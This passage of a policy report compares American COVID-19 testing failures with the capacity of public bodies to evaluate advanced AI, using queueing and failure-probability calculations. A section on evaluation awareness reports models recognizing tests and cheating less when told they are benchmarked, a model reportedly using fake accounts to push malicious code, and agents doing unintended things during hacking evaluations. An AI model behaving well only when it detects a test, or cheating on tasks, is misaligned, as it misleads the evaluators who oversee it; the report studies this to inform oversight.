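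The unofficial test also revealed a fault in the official one. In April 2016 Lanciotti's group and a private company compared the two, and a company representative wrote that the official test missed up to a third of cases. The CDC didn't tell the states. Its investigators later defended that decision, saying the information would have left laboratories unsure which test to use. In August the agency changed the official test to use a larger sample, after which the two performed about equally well. Lanciotti was defending his own design, but a later study he wrote with 14 other scientists supports the finding that the two became comparable. Without a second test, the CDC would have found it much harder to discover that the official one was missing cases.

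Lanciotti warned in 2016 that making state laboratories depend on CDC kits was a "fatal flaw". He preferred to send the laboratories a recipe and a list of suppliers, as the CDC had done for West Nile virus.

The laboratories had no firm right to use their own tests in either outbreak. During Zika, the FDA said it should not exempt them from authorization in an emergency, but the CDC told them they could go ahead if they took certain precautions. Their tests worked as an informal backup because the FDA chose not to enforce its position. In February 2020, laboratories could no longer count on the FDA not to enforce it.

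### Faster permission and worse tests

On 29 February 2020, the FDA relaxed its rules to let certified laboratories start testing before they applied for authorization. Seven laboratories notified the agency in the first week, 65 had done so by late March and 245 by 11 May. Many of their tests had problems, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had tests with faults in design or validation. The FDA later reviewed 125 applications for laboratories' own tests and found such faults in 82.

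Two-thirds is a high rate, but a test with a validation fault doesn't necessarily give wrong results, and the auditors could not say how much harm the faults did. A bad test at one hospital also didn't stop other laboratories from testing, whereas the CDC's bad kit had disabled most of the public network at once. But the public laboratories had checked the CDC's kit before using it. A test that a laboratory makes for itself gets no such check by a recipient, and weeks or months could pass before the FDA reviewed the data.

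The FDA went further with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. It expected researchers to be the main users and wanted to save its reviewers for diagnostic tests. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests without applying for authorization if they validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and included certain information with the product. Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had notified the agency, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech. At the start of May only 12 antibody tests had been through the FDA's emergency review.

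Some of these tests were very poor. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) reports that Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests it wrongly believed could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that 97% of people without antibodies would correctly test negative. The real figure was close to 20%, so about four in five people without antibodies would have tested positive. Other sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. Britain bought millions of tests that proved unusable when Oxford University checked them.

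On 4 May, seven weeks after relaxing the rule, the FDA tightened it. Manufacturers now had 10 business days to apply for authorization, and their tests had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a positive result to no more than 5% of people who had never been infected. A test that just met this standard could still mislead people. If everyone in a town of 1,000 took it and 50 had been infected, it would correctly identify 45 of them but also give false positives to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the people who tested positive would never have had the virus, and some might have stopped being careful as a result.

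The National Cancer Institute had also begun testing the products independently for the FDA. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of permitted products by November 2020, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, and West and colleagues put the total at 240 by May 2021. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* gives a figure of 225 and describes these as withdrawn authorizations, but most can't have been, since the FDA had authorized only 75 antibody and related immune tests by April 2021. The FDA stopped further sales but did not recall tests that customers had already bought.

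Jeff Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for antibody tests, later called the March policy flawed. The policy is the best American evidence against letting any company sell tests without an independent check. South Korea also let private companies enter the market quickly, but someone other than the seller checked each kit before patients' results depended on it. The FDA added that check for antibody tests only after they were on the market.

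More applicants also meant more work for the FDA. Its microbiology staff normally handled about 100 applications for diagnostic products a year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 emergency requests a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. Reviewers spent much of their time on newcomers. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 20 of 22 developers who had been through both emergency and ordinary FDA review won authorization for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of 159 who had been through neither. The survey covered only developers who chose to respond, but the gap is large and suggests that a regulator gets more usable capacity from organizations it already knows than from the same number of newcomers.

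### Companies that waited for a market

Companies didn't always use the permission they were given. The day the FDA opened the antibody market, it also told commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests that they could start selling before authorization if they applied for it within 15 business days. Few took up the offer. One of those few told the auditors that insurers wouldn't pay for its test until it was formally authorized. Authorization also brought some protection from lawsuits.

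Antibody tests had eager buyers from the start. Politicians described them as a way to reopen the economy, and consumers paid $40 to $150 of their own money for one. Companies that held back from making diagnostic tests in January and February had seen no such demand. A government that wants several suppliers ready at the start of an emergency may therefore have to promise to pay for their work even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

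### Shortages that hit every laboratory

Hundreds of laboratories can still stop at once if they all depend on the same supplies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In March 2020, American laboratories ran short of nasal swabs and of reagents, the chemicals used in the tests. The national emergency stockpile held neither. The government flew in swabs on military aircraft from northern Italy, then one of the worst-hit places in the world. The FDA contacted more than 1,000 manufacturers to find out where shortages might come next, and only about a third replied.

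The FDA eased the problem by letting laboratories substitute one product for another without a new authorization. It also gave priority to tests that didn't need scarce supplies. This was probably more useful than authorizing another test that used the same swabs and chemicals. Britain had the same shortage, and the Department of Health and Social Care lists both reagents and laboratory capacity as limits on its early expansion of testing.

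Developers had already competed for material to prove that their tests worked. In the auditors' survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to get virus samples or a substitute said getting them was at least somewhat challenging. The FDA responded by accepting artificial samples, made by adding viral material to human specimens, although these predict a test's performance on patients less reliably. It later sent developers a standard set of material so that users could compare tests.

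By the summer, the United States had authorized more than 100 tests, and large commercial laboratories were doing much of the testing. When infections surged again in June and July, those laboratories fell behind, and many patients waited a week or more for a result. A test loses much of its value when the result comes that late, because people are most contagious early in an infection, when their symptoms are mild or absent. Commercial companies had supplied the volume that the CDC could not, but the country then depended on a few of them.

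### What the United States changed afterwards

In May 2022 the health department adopted a plan for surge testing that includes selected laboratories outside the public system. A memorandum of understanding also brings the CDC, the FDA and the department's emergency preparedness office together with seven outside associations to share information about surge capacity. In 2024 the CDC signed contracts with five commercial laboratories, including Quest and LabCorp, to develop and run tests in future emergencies. The contracts come closest to fixing the problem of February 2020 because they pay for work by someone other than the CDC, while the memorandum doesn't oblige anyone to run a test.

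The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, convened 19 experts in January 2024 to discuss what was still missing. Some of them wanted outside developers under contract to produce a first test at the same time as the CDC, so that one failure would no longer leave the country without any. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) made four recommendations to the health department:

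- write a national testing strategy;
- update it after each emergency or exercise;
- set up a national forum for everyone involved in testing;
- make sure the forum meets regularly, before emergencies as well as during them.

All four recommendations were still open in GAO's latest update, which reflects what the department had told it by August 2026. Officials were finalizing a testing framework and expected to send it to GAO in December 2026. They cited the surge-testing memorandum as evidence of a forum, but GAO replied that the group left out hospitals, clinicians, academics and some federal agencies. GAO also saw no evidence of two-way discussion.

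The FDA has changed how it handles a rush of applications. During the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease that spreads through close contact, it gave priority to experienced developers that could make tests in large numbers. Officials told GAO that this increased testing capacity. The country had enough mpox tests overall, but patients in some areas had trouble getting one until the health department coordinated with commercial laboratories.

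The rules for laboratories' own tests remain less settled. The FDA stopped accepting new COVID-19 tests through its notification route in November 2021. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests like other medical devices, but a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025. Outside an emergency, certified laboratories can therefore still use their own tests without FDA review.

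The FDA published two draft policies in May 2024. One sets out what the agency would consider before allowing unauthorized tests during a declared emergency, and the other covers certain laboratories' tests before any emergency is declared. In 2025, GAO reported that the drafts only partly met an earlier recommendation for a policy on unauthorized tests. The drafts give laboratories some idea of what the FDA might allow, but not a commitment they can plan around.

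## How a single evaluator turns a surge into a long delay

An evaluator can be too slow, stop working or give a wrong answer. American COVID-19 testing had all three problems in 2020. The CDC's kit didn't work, many antibody tests gave wrong results, and by summer commercial laboratories were a week or more behind. Extra evaluators help much more with some of these problems than with others. The calculations below show why, using invented numbers except where a source is named.

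### Why queues form

Suppose a national agency can complete an average of 2.5 AI evaluations a week and receives an average of 2 requests a week. A queue still forms because requests arrive irregularly, some evaluations take much longer than others, and staff can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one evaluator takes requests in order. The gaps between requests and the lengths of the evaluations both vary at random, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The average time from request to result is then:

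average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an evaluator can complete 2.5 evaluations a week and receives 2 requests a week, the average time from request to completion is 1/(2.5 − 2), or 2 weeks. The evaluation itself takes two working days on average, so waiting accounts for four-fifths of that time. If arrivals rise to 2.4 a week, the average becomes 1/(2.5 − 2.4), or 10 weeks. A 20% increase in demand therefore makes the average delay five times as long and raises the average number of unfinished requests from 4 to 24.

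The formula overestimates the delay for an agency whose evaluations all take about the same time. If every evaluation took exactly two working days, the first average would be 1.2 weeks instead of 2. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue this close to its limit would take years to reach. Managers might see delays rise slowly for a long time without finding any single cause.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in widely used agent software, and 20 companies ask for an evaluation of their products in the same week. The agency can spare only half an evaluation a week beyond its ordinary work, so it needs about 20/0.5, or 40 weeks, to clear the backlog. The longest extra wait is about 8 weeks, for a request that arrives just behind the 20, because the agency must finish those first at 2.5 a week. The delay also affects companies that had nothing to do with the flaw. By the time the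 backlog is gone, about 100 requests have waited an average of 4 extra weeks each. If the agency received 2.4 ordinary requests a week instead of 2, clearing the backlog would take 200 weeks, or almost four years.

If outside evaluators add 5 evaluations a week, 5.5 a week can go towards the backlog, which clears in 20/5.5, or about 3.6 weeks. Total capacity has tripled, but the backlog clears 11 times as fast because all of the extra capacity goes towards it. But the outside evaluators have to start soon. If officials need six weeks to sign contracts and arrange access, 17 of the 20 extra requests are still waiting when the outside evaluators start. The backlog then lasts about nine weeks in total, and about four-fifths of the extra waiting happens in the first six.

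The extra capacity in this calculation could come from the agency itself. If the agency doubled its own speed, the average time would fall from 2 weeks to a third of a week. A second evaluator as fast as the first, working from the same queue, would cut it to about half a week. Delay is therefore a reason to have more capacity, but not in itself a reason to accept other organizations' results. The case for outside evaluators is practical, since an agency can't hire and train specialists in the middle of an incident and may not be able to afford them for the rest of the year.

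Extra evaluators also don't help much if something else is causing the delay. Suppose the agency must review every outside report before it counts, and can review only 3 reports a week in total. The backlog then shrinks by one request a week and takes 20 weeks to clear, however many laboratories help. The FDA's reviewers were in a similar position in the spring of 2020. A developer that lets only one outside team query its model at a time would have the same effect.

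### Triage and idle staff

An agency that can't add capacity can still change the order of its work. Suppose one of the two weekly requests is urgent, and staff drop other work for it. Urgent requests then take an average of 1/(2.5 − 1), or about 0.7 weeks, while the others take 3.3 weeks. The overall average is still 2 weeks, because this kind of triage only moves the delay onto less urgent work.

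Triage can lower the average wait if staff run short tests first. If a one-day test and a five-day test are both waiting, starting with the short one gives results after one day and six days, instead of five and six. In an emergency, it makes sense to look for quick tests that would settle an urgent question, such as whether a particular version of a model still deletes live data.

The agency needs reliable information to decide which requests are urgent, and early on it may not have any. If the first reports about a dangerous system are wrong, it could easily end up at the back of the queue. Many of the first reports that Wang and colleagues collected were wrong. Briefly reviewing every request reduces that risk but takes staff time. If urgent requests alone approach 2.5 a week, staff may never reach the rest unless the agency raises each request's priority as it waits.

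Spare capacity protects against this, but it looks wasteful when nothing is happening. Staff who can do 2.5 evaluations a week and receive 2 requests are idle for a fifth of the time. A budget office might reasonably cut capacity to 2.1 a week, leaving them idle less than 5% of the time. That 16% cut raises the average time a request takes from 2 weeks to 10, and the time to absorb 20 extra requests from 40 weeks to 200. The office would see the saving that year but may not see the full delay until there is an incident.

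Enough staff for 7.5 evaluations a week would be idle almost three-quarters of the time, and few governments would pay to employ them permanently. Standby contracts, like the CDC's with commercial laboratories, are cheaper because the contractor's staff have other work in calm periods. However, an AI laboratory's other customers may well want it at the same time.

### When evaluators fail together

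Suppose each evaluator has a 1 in 10 chance of being out of action when an incident begins, because of a faulty test, a cyberattack or a safety pause. A country with only one evaluator then has the same chance of having none available. If it has three and they fail independently, the chance that all three are out is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000.

Engineers who study nuclear power plants don't trust that multiplication, because a common-cause failure, like the swab and reagent shortages of 2020, can disable a part and its backup together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers estimate this risk from plant records. They count the failures that disabled one part, two parts and so on, and sort them by cause, such as a design error, the environment or a human mistake.

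If a fifth of each evaluator's risk comes from something that would stop all three, that shared cause alone stops them with a probability of 0.02. Independent failures add only about 0.0005, so the total is about 0.02, or 20 times the first estimate. Adding more evaluators of the same kind makes almost no difference, as the probability that all fail is about 0.027 with two evaluators and 0.020 with ten. With three evaluators that share only a tenth of their risk, it is lower than with those ten, at about 0.011.

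A fifth may be too high an estimate of the evaluators' shared risk. In an example from Ma and colleagues, about 1% of failures in a pair of motor-driven pumps disabled both, or about 3.5% when the cause was environmental. If only 1% of the evaluators' risk were shared, the probability that all three fail would be about 0.002. But nuclear engineers have worked for decades to prevent common-cause failures, and the number recorded fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. AI evaluation has no comparable record, and its evaluators have several obvious things in common.

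Evaluators often use the same public benchmarks, so a grading error in one of them would distort all their results. Laboratories in different countries may rent computers from the same cloud provider and lose access to them in the same outage. METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read most of their transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If other evaluators used the same model this way, they would all miss whatever it left out.

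Evaluators also build their tests in similar ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in its hacking tests to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused tests after its August incident, and before resuming them it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed their design. AISI described the incident as one of several across the sector in which agents did things during evaluations that their operators hadn't intended. Another such incident could lead several evaluators to pause testing at the same time.

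Developers' control over access needs separate treatment from random faults because it is a decision. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. If a developer has a 0.05 probability of shutting out every outsider during an incident, adding outside evaluators cannot bring the risk of having no independent result below 0.05, but a legal right of access could.

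Evaluators can also depend on the developer for their evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Still, even ten reviewers would have missed anything the report omitted if they had no other evidence.

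### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Adding evaluators doesn't remove this weakness, because the model has it whichever laboratory runs the test. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by the AISI researchers behind the work, adds that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

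Suppose a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If a second laboratory runs a similar test, it will get the same reassuring result, and officials will become more confident in a wrong answer.

When asked, models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. Commonly used benchmarks were easy to spot. Because the models were asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what models notice unprompted. Buying models from a different country wouldn't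 avoid the problem. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat, with and without an added line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up more widely, tests that newer models recognize will make them look safer than they are.

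Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and the correct and incorrect purposes moved its results in opposite directions. A shared test could therefore lead every evaluator to fail a safe model as easily as to pass a dangerous one.

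Developers' own reports don't yet settle the matter. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and this influenced a real choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

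Two capable evaluators can disagree about what the same improvement means. AISI and Anthropic both found that an older model, Claude Mythos 5, was the most aggressive they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized the test. A third laboratory running the same kind of test probably couldn't settle the question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Declining was honest, but during an incident it would leave officials without an answer.

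An evaluator with a different method could help more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to act during a test as it did with real users. This requires white-box access, which outside evaluators often lack. Evaluators could also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but the developer holds those records. Whichever method they choose, evaluators need to state clearly what they measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify the type of awareness involved.

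### When evaluators give wrong answers

Public laboratories knew the CDC's kit was broken because it reacted to samples with no virus in them. A wrong AI evaluation may show no such sign of error. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous system and a 10% chance of failing a safe one. Whether three evaluators are better than one then depends on the rule officials use to combine their answers.

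If one clearance is enough, the probability that at least one of the three evaluators wrongly clears a dangerous system is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, nearly three times the risk with a single evaluator. If two must clear it, the probability of a wrong clearance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. If all three must, it is 0.1³, or 0.001. The order reverses for safe systems, because requiring more clearances blocks more of them. The table also shows what happens if a fifth of each evaluator's errors come from a shared cause.

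| Rule for clearing a system | Dangerous system cleared, separate errors | Dangerous system cleared, a fifth shared | Safe system blocked, separate errors | Safe system blocked, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three | 0.271 | 0.241 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.241 |

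Shared errors bring every rule closer to the single evaluator's 0.1. About 20 times as many dangerous systems get through under the unanimity rule. The any-one rule becomes slightly safer because a dangerous system has fewer separate chances to pass. If all errors were shared, three evaluators would be no better than one under any rule. The any-one rule could also do worse than the table shows if developers sought out the most lenient evaluator.

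Whether clearance should require two of three evaluators or all three depends on how many of the systems are dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and the evaluators make errors independently. Moving from two of three to unanimity stops about 3 more dangerous systems and blocks about 219 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if clearing one dangerous system does more harm than blocking 81 safe ones. In an incident, officials already have some reason to suspect the systems they are testing. If half of them are dangerous, the figure drops from 81 to 9, so unanimity is much easier to justify for a suspect model's return than for a routine release.

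So extra evaluators reliably shorten a queue if testing is what holds it up. They protect against breakdown only to the extent that they don't share the same weaknesses, and they prevent wrong answers only if they make different mistakes and officials combine their results under a suitable rule. The same capacity can't be used for both speed and checking. The agency and its helpers can do 7.5 evaluations a week, but if every system needs three, they can settle only 2.5 cases a week, the same as the agency alone, and the 20 extra requests again take 40 weeks to clear. Under the two-of-three rule, officials can save some of that time by using the third evaluator only when the first two disagree. An average case then needs about 2.2 evaluations, and the backlog clears in about 14 weeks with no change in the error rates.

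## Which public bodies can test advanced AI now

Several American agencies share the job of testing advanced AI before its release. The one created for that purpose, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, which leaves little spare capacity. Britain spends roughly eight times as much on a body with no legal power over developers. The European Union's regulator has legal powers that neither CAISI nor the British body has. No public body in these places has the sole right to test a model, but some control things an outside evaluator would need.

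### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models:

- the Treasury;
- the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications;
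- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks.

The Commerce Department, whose standards institute NIST houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role.

The review starts with a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold set by officials counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

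A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no date for public release. Press reports often described the period as 30 days before public release, which Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out is a mistake. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the order has no criteria for choosing them.

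Under the last clause of section 3, none of this authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing requirement this way anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would support one and the courts would quickly block it.

Section 3 would help little in the database case. It deals with hacking ability, so an agent that deletes its customers' records by mistake might never come near the threshold. It also covers models that are about to be released, and the agent is already on sale. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which could help if a model were attacking known weaknesses. But the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, hadn't specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced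 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

A classified benchmark also makes errors harder to find. A developer that gets a surprising score from the government can't check the benchmark unless officials share it, whereas public laboratories could check the CDC's COVID-19 kit. The order lets officials decide when it is "appropriate" to share their assessments with developers and researchers.

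### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it wouldn't describe the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies had commented on a draft but couldn't scan or photograph the final text, so they now rely largely on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, September 2026). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

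People briefed at the meetings gave most of the known details to Axios for an August *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves, but not open models, which anyone can download. A closed model is covered if it has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security, but the framework defines neither condition. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government would keep each submitted model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and officials from several offices would review it.

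The sources also said employees would have limited access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If that's right, then for up to a month the government could be almost the only organization able to test the model. The developer would have agreed to this in advance, but it would still be a problem if officials missed something an outside laboratory would have caught.

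Officials can download open models without anyone's permission, so leaving them out matters less for testing than it might seem. CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write cyberattacks, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). A voluntary scheme was never likely to bring in Chinese developers. American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

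Some of the missing details would matter in an emergency. The final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and in September industry sources still didn't know how to contact the government about a model or who would review it. Companies that missed the briefing may not join the scheme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

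It's also unclear what happens if the government hasn't finished after 30 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the developer then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. A firm deadline would protect developers from a backlog, but it would let some models out before anyone had properly examined them. More evaluators would ease that problem, but the reported framework has no known provision for them.

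### CAISSI's money and independence

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized under the new name in 2025. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. That made it developers' main route to government testing but not the only one, and the 2026 order has since given the NSA a central role in pre-release review.

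Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Access after release would be especially useful in an incident. Khanna's letter cites reports that the centre removed documents about its testing agreements, but their removal doesn't show that the agreements ended.

Estimates of the centre's budget vary. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, while budget slides from NIST (2026) show $11 million and a request for $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers it far too low for the centre's duties. Some of these figures may include money that others leave out. Even $28 million would be about a third of what Britain spends.

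No reliable headcount is available, but the $10 million budget gives some idea of the limit. If each technical employee cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the budget would cover about 33 people, provided none of it went to computing. At $400,000 in computing credits each, 25 inquiries like METR's at OpenAI would use up the whole budget, with nothing left for salaries.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left the job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Fall resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while keeping his main job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* describes both departures as resignations, while Khanna cites reports that the White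 House pushed both men out.

In June, days after Trump signed the order, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News, and Khanna asked for the specific justification in his letter that month. The centre still wasn't publishing in November. A state government or hospital that used to read its evaluations can no longer do so, even if the testing continues.

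In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the article carried by ABC News.

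Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters hope that the centre will gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

The practical reason for the move deserves some weight, because a finding is useful in an emergency only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and shorter lines of communication could save days. But if the centre doesn't publish its findings, nobody outside can tell whether officials have altered them, so the move would be easier to defend if publication resumed. The hope for more money is harder to assess. NIST had already asked by June for the increase to $28 million, months before the reported move, so the request is little evidence of whether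 closeness to the White House helps.

### Is the voluntary system really a licence?

Critics from quite different political camps say companies effectively have to cooperate with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies have seen what happens when the government objects to a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for its approval to release the model widely. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will cooperate even without a legal duty.

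The free-market Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open licensing system. The FDA has to judge a drug under rules set by Congress, and a company can dispute the decision, but an AI developer has no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. Anthropic says that before the export controls arrived, it had tested its model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe.

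On the other hand, no US law makes it illegal to sell an AI model without permission, as a licensing system would, and the order expressly rejects licensing. The export controls aren't evidence of how the framework works, because officials used them under a separate legal power, seven weeks before showing companies the framework. The framework doesn't cover open models or many less advanced ones. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security, which is critical of the order, suggests that the leading developers may welcome a partnership that gives them official approval and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

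Some critics also accept that the government may have had good reason to act. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The senators who wrote to the administration in August (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) allowed that the government may have been responding to real security concerns, and objected mainly to opaque and unpredictable decisions.

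The June events show that the government can delay a release it worries about, by request or by force. They don't show that every developer of an advanced model must get its approval, so "informal veto" seems a better description than "licence". A good test would be a company releasing a covered model without offering it for review. The system would look voluntary if officials left the company alone, but the critics would be right if officials used another export rule against it.

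Even an informal veto affects whose tests count. If ten outside laboratories found a model safe, its developer might still wait for the officials who could make trouble for it.

### Britain, the European Union and Germany

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest testing budget of the national bodies covered here. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), puts it at £66 million a year and says AISI also has priority access to computing power and pays higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. But AISI has no statutory right to examine a model, so it depends on developers to grant access voluntarily. In September, reports suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models, though Anthropic did let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

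LawAI sees an advantage in AISI's lack of enforcement power, because developers can speak more freely to scientists who don't also enforce rules against them. But in an incident, the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse to cooperate.

The EU's AI Office can require developers to let it test general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this only when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the law, or when the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can demand access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can also order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw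 it from the European market.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models, but Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can come from the act's scientific panel, which has up to 60 members, or from elsewhere. This is close to having one decision-maker and many testers. It would be most useful in an emergency if the experts already had contracts and working tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This is a start on those preparations, but the sum is small compared with AISI's annual budget.

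The office also has duties besides testing models. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Without enough people who know how to examine a model, the office can make only limited use of its legal right to do so.

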